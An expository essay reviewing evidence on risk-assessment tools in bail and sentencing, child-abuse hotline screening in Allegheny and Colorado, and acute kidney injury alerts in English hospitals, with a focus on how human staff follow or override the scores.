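Most of these tools use old statistical methods, although people often call them AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and could identify only one machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also cite a review of six pretrial tools that found moderate accuracy, with an area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1, so a tool at 0.7 ranks about three in ten such pairs wrongly.

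Long questionnaires don't necessarily make risk scores more accurate. In one comparison that Schwarting and Ulbricht cite, a model that used only age and criminal history was right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS.

COMPAS became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. Later work showed that if recorded reoffending is more common in one group, an imperfect score cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also make each kind of error equally often in both. A court therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more.

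### What happens to the score in court

Much of the argument about COMPAS assumed that judges follow its scores. Angèle Christin investigated whether they did in *Algorithms in practice* (2017), which compared criminal courts with web newsrooms, where analytics programs show journalists how many people are reading each article. In both places, she found decoupling between the tools' intended and actual use. Journalists and legal staff limited the tools' influence by dragging their feet, gaming the numbers or openly criticising the tools.

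Schwarting and Ulbricht describe what Christin saw in the courts. Pretrial and probation officers dutifully added the scores to defendants' files, but no judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer mentioned one in the hearings she attended. The score sheets usually came near the end of long files, and they had no handwritten notes on them, unlike other pages. Judges told her that they ignored the scores and relied on their own training and experience.

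Some probation officers adjusted the information they entered until the tool produced the score they thought the defendant deserved. A judge who read that score might mistake it for an independent check on the officer's opinion, even though that opinion had partly determined the score.

This evidence makes it risky to assume that a biased or inaccurate score leads directly to a biased or inaccurate decision. It can't show that the scores had no effect, because a judge might glance at a score and be influenced by it without writing anything down, and judges have professional reasons to say that they think for themselves.

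Schwarting and Ulbricht explain the judges' behaviour with a distinction from organisation theory. A *conditional program* is a strict rule of the form "if A, then B". A *purposive program* sets a goal and leaves people to choose the means. COMPAS is a conditional program, because the same answers always produce the same score. But the court uses that score within a purposive program, as one piece of information among many in seeking a just sentence. The judge decides how much the score should count and remains responsible for the result.

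Schwarting and Ulbricht argue that the score is not very useful to judges. Much of the information behind it is already in the case file, and nobody has specified how much weight it should carry. Judges also have to give legal reasons for their sentences, and a secret calculation doesn't provide any. The scores were introduced as part of an effort to manage crowded courts more efficiently, so ignoring them can also be a way for judges to defend their professional independence against managers. They conclude that fixing the statistical model may do little to reduce discrimination if the court's rules and habits stay the same.

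That conclusion is sound, but their account is more favourable to judges than the evidence warrants. They stress what a judge can learn in person from a defendant's words, expressions and gestures, and say that no machine could do this. They do not test whether this information improves judges' decisions, and some of the research on bail suggests that it often makes them worse.

### Kentucky and Virginia

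In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. The law professor Megan Stevenson used court records to compare decisions before and after the change. In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points (The Intercept, 2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

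The law had a smaller effect on who got out of jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points, about nine times as much, if judges had followed every recommendation. Presumably many of the defendants who no longer had to pay bail would otherwise have paid it and been released.

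Something similar happened in a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect lasted no more than two months.

In a presentation of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright reports that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. A judge may know relevant things that the score leaves out, so two defendants with 10 points each may differ. Even so, giving defendants the same recommendation could not guarantee that judges would treat them alike.

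Albright's more recent paper (2025) shows that a recommendation affects judges' decisions separately from the risk score. Judges in Kentucky received an explicit recommendation in some cases and not in others, which created a natural experiment. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient bail 30–40% more common in borderline cases. The likely reason is that a judge who releases someone without a recommendation takes all the blame if that person commits a serious crime, while a judge who followed an official recommendation can cite it in their defence.

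Elections also change how judges treat the advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour soon returned to normal, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. Greater scrutiny seems to have made judges more cautious but no better at choosing whom to detain.

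Virginia introduced its sentencing tool in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied sentences before and after the change. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study's 2024 version, judges often departed from the recommendations and followed them less over time. They were more lenient towards some defendants based on age, marital status and employment, and gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice implied.

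Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, so a risk score counts youth against them, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old with a high score may still agree with the prediction. Leniency would be a mistake if sentencing aimed only to prevent crime, but it has other aims. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool consistently would have shortened sentences and reduced the number of people in prison, but slightly increased reoffending.

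A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### The case for less discretion

If judges are rejecting good advice, perhaps they should have less freedom to do so. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City. They estimated that if judges had followed its predictions, crime by released defendants (mostly failure to appear in court) could have fallen by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

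Such an estimate is difficult because the court finds out whether Maria would come back only if the judge releases her. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. If the judge jails her, she might not have behaved like released people with similar records, because the judge may have acted on something the records omit, such as a gang tattoo.

Kleinberg and colleagues got round much of this because cases went to judges more or less at random and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers can have the algorithm choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. That leaves 80, the same number as the strict judge released, and the outcomes of both groups are known because everyone in them was released. If the algorithm's 80 commit fewer crimes, it chose better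 than the strict judge.

For the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about risk. They also chose to study bail because the law told these judges to consider only the defendant's risk. In sentencing, an apparent prediction error might instead reflect a judge's views about punishment.

The judges did surprisingly badly with the riskiest defendants, releasing people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and jailed low-risk people accused of something serious.

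The most telling result came from a model that predicted judges' decisions without any information about who later offended. Following its predictions would have reduced crime more than following the judges' actual decisions. The model had learned the judges' general policy but left out their variation from case to case, so much of that variation must have been noise. This is evidence against Schwarting and Ulbricht's faith in the hearing.

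Later studies of overrides reached similar conclusions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, about six of the 62 judges studied, did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were more likely to detain defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of misbehaviour.

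There is a serious argument for limiting judges' discretion. Judges disagree with one another, react to irrelevant details and override risk scores in ways that can hurt Black defendants. A rule would at least treat two people with the same record in the same way. Letting judges keep full discretion because they are human and experienced harms some defendants.

The New York result comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) analysed the same data while assuming less about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors about risk, and that outcomes would improve if an algorithm took over the decisions where they made those errors. Whether it should take over all the judges' decisions depended on the weight given to each kind of error.

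### The trial in Dane County

Dane County ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers could see the PSA in only a randomly chosen half of first hearings. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found that showing the score had little overall effect.

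The final report by Danser and colleagues found that the score affected commissioners' decisions. Among defendants with a high new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score, compared with 58% when it was hidden. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of defendants whose scores were visible committed a new crime, compared with 27% of those whose scores were hidden, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

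*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests to compare the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the score, and the score alone. An earlier version (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how many decisions matched the recommendation.

| Recommendation and decision | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
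| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Score cash bail, commissioner signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Score signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Decisions matched the software's recommendation 70% of the time when the commissioner could not see it, and about 76% of the time when it was visible. A court that reported only the second figure would seem to rely heavily on its software, although most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The overall use of cash bail barely changed, rising from 25.2% to 25.6%. When commissioners could see the recommendations, they still rejected nearly half of those for cash bail, but only 11% of those for a signature bond.

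Randomisation gives researchers a way around the missing outcomes. A decision is an error if a person gets a signature bond and then commits a crime, or if a person has to post cash bail but would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Researchers can't count the second kind directly, but random assignment means that both halves of the trial contain, on average, the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. If one half gives signature bonds to ten more of these people, it must have imposed ten fewer unnecessary cash bails. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in error rates between the two halves, even though they can't know either rate.

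In an invented example, each half has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, 700 get signature bonds, and 100 of them commit crimes. With the score, 700 still get signature bonds, but only 90 of them commit crimes. The score has prevented ten wrong releases and ten unnecessary bails, or 20 errors in 1,000 cases.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions made with the score and those made without it. The overrides did not seem to improve either.

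Testing the score alone was harder. Judges did not follow it automatically in any hearing, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The table shows that in most disagreements the score was harsher than the judge. In those cases the defendant got a signature bond, so the outcome is on record. Following the score would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. The differences in wrongful releases were mostly not significant.

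Whether the commissioner or the score is better overall depends on how much weight each type of error gets. For new crimes, the commissioner was clearly better if an unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release that ends in a crime. At lower weights, the researchers could not tell which was better. The score alone was never clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100. They also had Llama 3, an open-weight language model, make the decisions from the same information, and it too was harsher than the commissioner. That model is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

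### Why the predicted gain may not appear

The New York and Dane County studies tested different things, so their results need not conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model from a very large number of local cases. Dane County used a nine-factor score that did not work well there. Danser and colleagues found that people with high scores for missing court did so only a little more often than people with low scores.

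The comparisons also differed in how strict the algorithm could be. In New York, the researchers matched the algorithm's jailing rate to the judges' and asked who chose better. In Dane County, the recommendations called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners imposed it in about 25%. A more lenient threshold in the local formula would therefore have avoided some of the unnecessary bail. The trial is good evidence against following that county's recommendations automatically, but weaker evidence against a better model with a carefully chosen threshold.

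Even an excellent model might improve judges' decisions very little. It can improve a decision only when the judge would otherwise have decided differently, and those are the cases in which judges are most inclined to override it. A judge who accepts 75% of the recommendations may therefore be rejecting nearly all of the ones that would have made a difference. Those overrides help only if the judge can tell good advice from bad.

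The bail decision may also have little effect on how defendants behave. Danser and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of defendants in Dane County would change their behaviour because of the type of bail. If that is right, no score could have done much by improving the choice between a signature bond and a few hundred dollars of cash bail. The researchers offer both this explanation and the score's poor accuracy as best guesses.

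Forcing judges to follow a tool would prevent overrides, but it would not fix a weak score, a bad threshold or an ineffective decision. In *Judging Risk* (2020), Brandon Garrett and John Monahan take a middle course, calling for clearer information for judges and more structure for their decisions. They point out that criminal justice lacks the detailed regulations on risk assessment that other areas of law have. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that a court should also check which judges' overrides improve on the algorithm. Six judges in their study beat the algorithm and 56 did not, so taking discretion away from everyone would also take it from the six who used it well.

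Dane County decided to print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody before its own results were in. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a December memo that the practice would start on 3 January 2020. The final report came four years later and found no benefit and no harm. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* described the findings and still listed the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use.

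## Screening child-abuse reports in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, hotline staff have used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate. A wrong decision can send an official into the home of a family that has done nothing wrong, or leave a child in danger.

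Like bail judges, hotline staff can override the score. In the tool's first year, a software fault showed them some wrong scores, so researchers could check what staff did when the score was wrong in a known way.

### From the call to the decision

State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of physical or sexual abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate other reports, which include allegations of neglect, truancy and drug use by parents. These discretionary reports make up about four-fifths of the total, according to the *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), published by the county's Department of Human Services (DHS). The tool affects decisions only on these reports.

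Suppose a teacher rings to say that a nine-year-old boy keeps coming to school hungry. A call screener writes down the allegation, checks the names against the county's records and adds anyone else in the household. The screener then runs the tool, which uses hundreds of facts about these people, such as earlier reports to the hotline, criminal records and mental-health treatment, to produce a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

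The first version combined two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. The screen showed only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the household, so a worker who saw a 17 couldn't tell whether it meant that a foster placement was likely or that another report was.

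If any child scored 18 or more on the foster-care model, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff could still close the report if a supervisor approved.

The investigators who visit families never see the score, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024). The same document explains why the county wanted a tool. Screeners had always been able to look up the records, but they could not read and make sense of all of them for each call. They were investigating almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closing one in four of the highest-risk ones. (The risk levels here are the tool's own, so these figures show how often staff disagreed with it, and not how often they were wrong.)

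### When the screen showed the wrong score

The fault occurred because the database queries that fed the tool sometimes returned a zero where the county's records held real information. If the hungry boy's mother had been the subject of three earlier reports, the tool might have counted none and shown a score of 12 instead of the correct 17. Most scores were still right or close to right.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the accident as an experiment because it would have been unethical to deliberately give staff false information about real children. They recalculated the score that each report should have had and compared it with the one on the screen. They analysed 11,802 reports, after leaving out those that the law required staff to investigate and those about families already under investigation, because nobody had made a real choice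 about them.

The first question was whether staff used the tool at all, since a worker who never looked at the score would not be affected by its errors. Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but the mix of reports they investigated changed. The share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, and fell among low-risk reports. So the scores, or the rules attached to them, did affect staff decisions.

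The main test compares reports that had similar scores on the screen but different correct scores. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. If staff had simply followed the score on the screen, the two shares would have been the same.

Staff did equally well with the most serious underestimates. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when the foster-care score on the screen was more than 12 points too low.

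Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the screen labelled mandatory by mistake, which is less than the 66% for all reports with that label but still a majority. Below the top of the scale, staff treated reports with inflated scores much the same as reports with correct ones.

The imbalance has several possible explanations. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a labelled report, but not to investigate an unlabelled one. Many people would also rather make an unnecessary visit than miss a child in danger. And some of the 57% may have been good decisions, because the "correct" score is only what the tool would have produced without the fault, and a phone call about a family with a modest score can still be alarming.

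Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the rest. Investigators could not have been following the scores, because they had not seen them. But they had access to much of the same family history as the screeners, so the two groups' judgements were not fully independent.

### Why workers could resist the errors

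De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss several reasons why automation bias mostly didn't lead staff to accept the low scores. The screener had heard the call, or read an account of it, and the tool had not used what the caller said. Staff could also open the county's records themselves, so when the query returned a zero for the mother's earlier reports, they could still find the three reports. They had the authority to act on what they found, with a supervisor's agreement where the label required it.

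These errors were easier to catch because the fault removed information from the calculation but left it intact in the records, where workers could check it. If a clerk had entered the wrong name in the original record, the worker and the algorithm would have relied on the same mistake. The study is therefore strong evidence that people can catch errors when they have a separate, accurate source to check, but weaker evidence about errors in general.

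The order of work may also have helped. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) write in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that screeners assessed the report and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. A screener who has already decided that a family needs a visit is less likely to change their mind after seeing a score of 12.

Experience is harder to preserve because hotlines have high staff turnover. The staff in the study had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether later recruits would do as well. Lingwei Cheng, in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job without the tool. When the tool is working normally, following it closely could help or harm,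 depending on whether the scores are more accurate than the workers' own judgement. During a fault, it would probably do harm.

Staff can also correct individual cases without finding the fault. A worker who investigates the hungry boy's family despite a score of 12 has prevented one possible error, but unless somebody asks why the score was so low, the queries will keep returning zeros. The screen showed the score without an explanation or the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have spotted the fault if they had seen those facts, but also recognise that a neat summary might have persuaded staff to stop opening the original records.

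### What the staff knew about the tool

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the county's offices to see how staff used the scores. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool. Two supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, an average of six to seven minutes each.

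Staff pieced together an account of what was happening in the family from the details of the allegation, and used it to decide how much weight to give the score. They knew things about the family that the model could not use. They also knew that the model predicted events over two years, while they had to judge whether a child needed a visit now.

They knew much less about the tool itself. The county had trained them, but they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted the data. One asked a researcher to explain the tool. Some tried to find out by running it again with slightly different information and watching the score change, but their conclusions were not always accurate, according to Allegheny County DHS. Rerunning the tool can show that adding a person raises the score, but it can't reliably show why, because the tool has hundreds of inputs.

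They also felt that the county paid little attention to their feedback on the tool. Some felt pressure to follow its scores, or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree. So the people best placed to notice odd scores had no clear idea of what a normal score should be, and little reason to report a strange one.

Staff also learn little about their overrides from the job itself, because they find out more only about the families they chose to visit. This is the same selective labels problem that arises with bail.

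Allegheny County DHS views the algorithm more favourably than the screeners did. It cites the large body of research on errors in human judgement and suggests that the screeners' doubts came partly from not knowing how the tool worked. These points are fair, but the screeners' caution also protected families from the faulty scores, and better training would need to preserve it.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

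Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions from August 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical rule under which the tool decided, and every child in a report scoring 15 or more was investigated. They reported that the shares of Black and white children investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points under the rule, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions.

Just before the researchers presented the paper, the county told them that their data contained errors, including duplicate identity numbers for some children, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table uses their corrected figures.

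| Group of decisions | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff investigated, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone would investigate (15 or more) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool gave the mandatory label | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The result for the tool alone depends partly on the cut-off. Investigating every report at 15 or above would have covered 58% of children, well above the share that staff investigated, and a rule that investigates more people can produce a larger gap. The last row suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because the mandatory label covered just 26% of children and still produced a wider gap than staff did.

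The first two rows show that staff had a gap of 7.8 points before the tool arrived and 7.1 points with it. Staff reduced the disparity compared with an automatic system that the county never used, but their own decisions hardly changed overall.

Part of the difference seems to come from how staff treated old records. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If the county's records hold more about Black families, giving old entries less weight will narrow the gap even when the worker isn't thinking about race.

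A smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions. A county that tossed a coin for each report would eliminate the gap but miss many children in danger. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that investigating one group at a higher rate may be justified if its children face more danger, perhaps because their families are poorer.

By Stapleton and colleagues' measure of accuracy, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children in the original analysis, and staff using the tool were right for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the staff for 50.4%. The researchers no longer think anyone can tell from these data which was more accurate.

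Even a stable result would have been hard to interpret, because a decision counted as right if it matched the later reports and foster placements that the tool had been built to predict. A visit can itself change whether a child is placed in foster care. Staff who were trying to judge present danger would also be scored as wrong for doing their job, which the researchers compare to scoring a player at a game they are not playing. Judging the staff properly requires a measure of harm to children that comes from outside the child-protection agency.

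### The trial in Colorado

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills had such a measure because they linked the children in their experiment to hospital records from across Colorado. The experiment, reported in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool from the same developers in one Colorado county, which Allegheny's documents name as Larimer.

In Allegheny County, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to go through new reports. They read out the account of the call, look up the family's history and agree on whether to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households to two groups, and the team could see each child's score, from 1 to 20, in only one of them. The trial covered 4,681 children, and households stayed in the same group if they were reported again.

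The tool estimated the chance that a child would be removed to foster care within two years, mostly from the family's past contact with child protection. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance and a score of 20 meant 48%. The tool did not use the new allegation, and the teams knew this. It also did not recommend a decision or set a default. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

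Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had the tool, at about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. The p-value was 0.068, so a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. The researchers' index of harm, which combines six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, with a p-value of 0.046.

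This result is encouraging but not conclusive. All six components fell, but no single fall was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers had chosen the components before the trial but had not specified how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results. For 11% of the children assigned to the tool, a temporary failure kept the score off the screen. These children did no better than the control group, which supports the finding.

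Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and the rate for high-scoring children hardly changed, so extra investigations of high-scoring families don't explain the result. Teams with the tool picked different children to investigate. When the team had seen the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% otherwise, and the children whom teams decided not to visit had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards.

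The clearest example is children who scored 20, the highest possible score. Without the tool, those who got no investigation went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, this fell to 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the fall). Teams still closed some of these reports, but they had become better at choosing which ones. Grimon and Mills estimate that forcing teams to investigate every such family would therefore have achieved little more.

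The meeting notes give some idea of how the score helped. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely by about the same amount to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". A high score seems to have prompted them to ask what had changed in a family with a long history. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Perhaps the tool saved teams the work of piecing together an old file and left more time for the new allegation.

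The differences in wording are small, and Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any prompt to consider the family's history would have had the same effect. But the result fits Allegheny's experience with the faulty scores. In both places, staff did best when they had information that the algorithm lacked and were free to use it.

The Allegheny case also shows how a tool can improve decisions without many people obeying it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said that it relied too much on history or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. These are reasonable objections to this kind of tool,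 but workers could raise them in every case, so they don't show that a particular score is wrong.

### The tool since then

Allegheny County still uses its tool, but a second version replaced the faulty one in late 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS (2019). The later versions predict only removal from the home, because a high score on the re-referral model could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. On its current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County DHS says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". If the model still predicts removal, that description overstates what the score measures, because removal is a decision by the authorities and some harmed children stay at home.

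Newer research is more favourable to the tool on race than Cheng and colleagues' figures. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that introducing the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals. Allegheny County DHS reports that, in the 2023 version of the paper, the gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6% to 1.8%. To allow for other changes in the county over the same years, the study used reports that the tool could not affect as a comparison. Cheng and colleagues' before-and-after figures are not adjusted for such changes and stop in 2018. The two studies also addressed different questions, because a score can help staff treat families more equally even if following it automatically would widen the gap.

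Two of the three authors helped to build the tool, but a separate evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford researchers also found that the gap in investigations had narrowed, by 32%. The county's summary of that evaluation cites the Colorado trial as further support and describes its reduction in hospitalisation gaps as statistically significant. But Grimon and Mills have since found an error in how their software ran an earlier test, and the latest version of their paper reports that the reductions in health gaps are large but not statistically significant.

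The rules around the score have also changed. By April 2024, if a household with a child under 16 scored 18 to 20, the software displayed "high-risk protocol" instead of a number and selected an investigation by default. If a household scored 1 to 12 and every child was at least seven, it displayed "low-risk protocol" and selected closing the report by default. Supervisors can override both defaults, and Allegheny County DHS says they regularly do.

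De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a rule only for high scores in the system they studied. Staff were best at catching underestimates, but the default for low scores could make those errors harder to correct. If the old fault came back and gave the hungry nine-year-old a 12 instead of a 17, the screener would see a low-risk label and a report already set to close. A supervisor would have to reverse that default before anyone visited the boy's home.

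## Kidney-injury alerts in hospitals

In acute kidney injury (AKI), the kidneys lose some or all of their ability to work, usually within hours or days. Dehydration, sepsis and heart attacks can cause it. It often has no symptoms of its own, so a doctor treating a patient for something else can miss it and keep prescribing drugs that make it worse. The UK Renal Registry's *Acute kidney injury (AKI) in England* (2025) reports 710,532 episodes in 2024. Of the people who had one, 16.6% died within 30 days, although many were already very ill and the kidney injury did not cause all of these deaths.

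Since March 2015, English hospital laboratories have had to run an algorithm that checks blood tests for acute kidney injury (AKI). NHS England (2014) ordered this because patients were dying after delays in detection. A national inquiry had estimated that a quarter to a third of cases were preventable.

Call screeners in Allegheny County had to decide whether to believe a prediction about a family. A kidney alert is much simpler and, by its own definition, usually right. But the hospital still has to get the result to someone who can act on it, and that person has to know what to do.

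### How the algorithm grades a blood test

Muscles produce a waste product called creatinine, and healthy kidneys clear it from the blood, so its level rises when the kidneys fail. Whenever a laboratory measures a patient's creatinine, the algorithm looks for earlier results to use as a baseline. The baseline can be the lowest result from the past seven days or the median of results from 8 to 365 days ago. The algorithm then grades the rise. The UK Renal Registry's *Acute Kidney Injury Warning Algorithm Best Practice Guidance* (2014) gives these thresholds for adults, with creatinine in micromoles per litre:

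| Stage | Rise in creatinine |
|---|---|
| 1 | To more than 1.5 times the baseline, or by more than 26 within 48 hours |
| 2 | To more than 2 times the baseline |
| 3 | To more than 3 times the baseline, or to more than 1.5 times the baseline and above 354 |

Suppose Margaret, who is 74, comes into hospital with a chest infection. Her creatinine is 170, and the median of her GP's tests over the past year is 80. Dividing 170 by 80 gives about 2.1, which puts her at stage 2. A creatinine of 130 would have put her at stage 1, and anything over 240 at stage 3.

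A smaller rise counts if it is fast enough. If creatinine rises from 80 to 110 within 48 hours, the ratio is only 1.4, but the increase of 30 is enough for stage 1. The same rule can produce false alarms in people with stable chronic kidney disease. Someone whose creatinine goes from 200 to 230 also reaches stage 1, although their level may vary by that much without any new injury. A bad baseline can also cause a false alarm. Blood drawn from an arm with a drip in it can give a falsely low reading, which makes the next accurate test look like a sharp rise.

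The algorithm can also miss cases. If Margaret had no earlier tests on record, her first result of 170 would produce only a comment that her creatinine was high and that the cause might be acute or chronic. If the next day's result was 180, the algorithm would compare it with 170 and issue no alert. The same could happen if the hospital had two records for her and the old tests were in the other one.

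### Detection, alert and response

National guidance divides the process into three phases. In the detection phase, the algorithm finds a suspicious rise and produces a result of 1, 2 or 3. In the alert phase, this result reaches the people treating the patient. In the response phase, they examine her, look for the cause and change her treatment.

The algorithm only detects the injury. NHS England (2014) told hospitals that it "will not in itself generate an alert". At a minimum, the injury's stage appears among the patient's other test results, where a doctor will see it after logging in and looking. A hospital can add a pop-up, a phone call or a list on a ward's electronic whiteboard, but the directive requires none of these.

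The national algorithm was meant to end cases where one hospital's software would identify a patient and another's would not. It standardised the result but let each hospital decide how to use it, much as the areas of Los Angeles could treat the same housing score differently. If a laboratory did not have enough staff to telephone every result, the guidance advised it to raise the problem with the people who pay for the laboratory service.

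### Two hospitals

Bailey, Pierides and colleagues (2020), in *Dismembering organisation*, report a three-year ethnographic study of how two English hospitals, which they call X and Y, used the algorithm. They conducted 49 interviews and observed for 37 days, 28 of them at Hospital X.

Hospital X had an experienced in-house improvement team and an advanced electronic patient record, to which it connected the algorithm directly. When the algorithm flagged Margaret, staff would see a prompt to confirm the diagnosis. If they did, further prompts would take them through a *care bundle*, a set of actions for treating the condition. They had to look for a cause such as sepsis, test her urine within 24 hours, stop certain blood-pressure drugs, repeat the creatinine test and discuss her with a specialist. Each ward also held a "safety huddle" twice a day, when one shift handed over to the next, and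 the improvement team added kidney injury to the huddle's checklist.

Hospital Y had no comparable record system, so it hired two specialist nurses. They checked every result the algorithm produced, decided whether the patient really had a kidney injury, told the ward, and started a paper checklist. They then followed the patient's care and helped the ward staff with it.

Bailey and colleagues looked at three "interruptions", situations where the algorithm did not work as expected and people had to step in. False alarms caused the least trouble. At X, staff could reject the diagnosis when the prompt appeared, and at Y the nurses could filter out a false alarm before it reached the ward.

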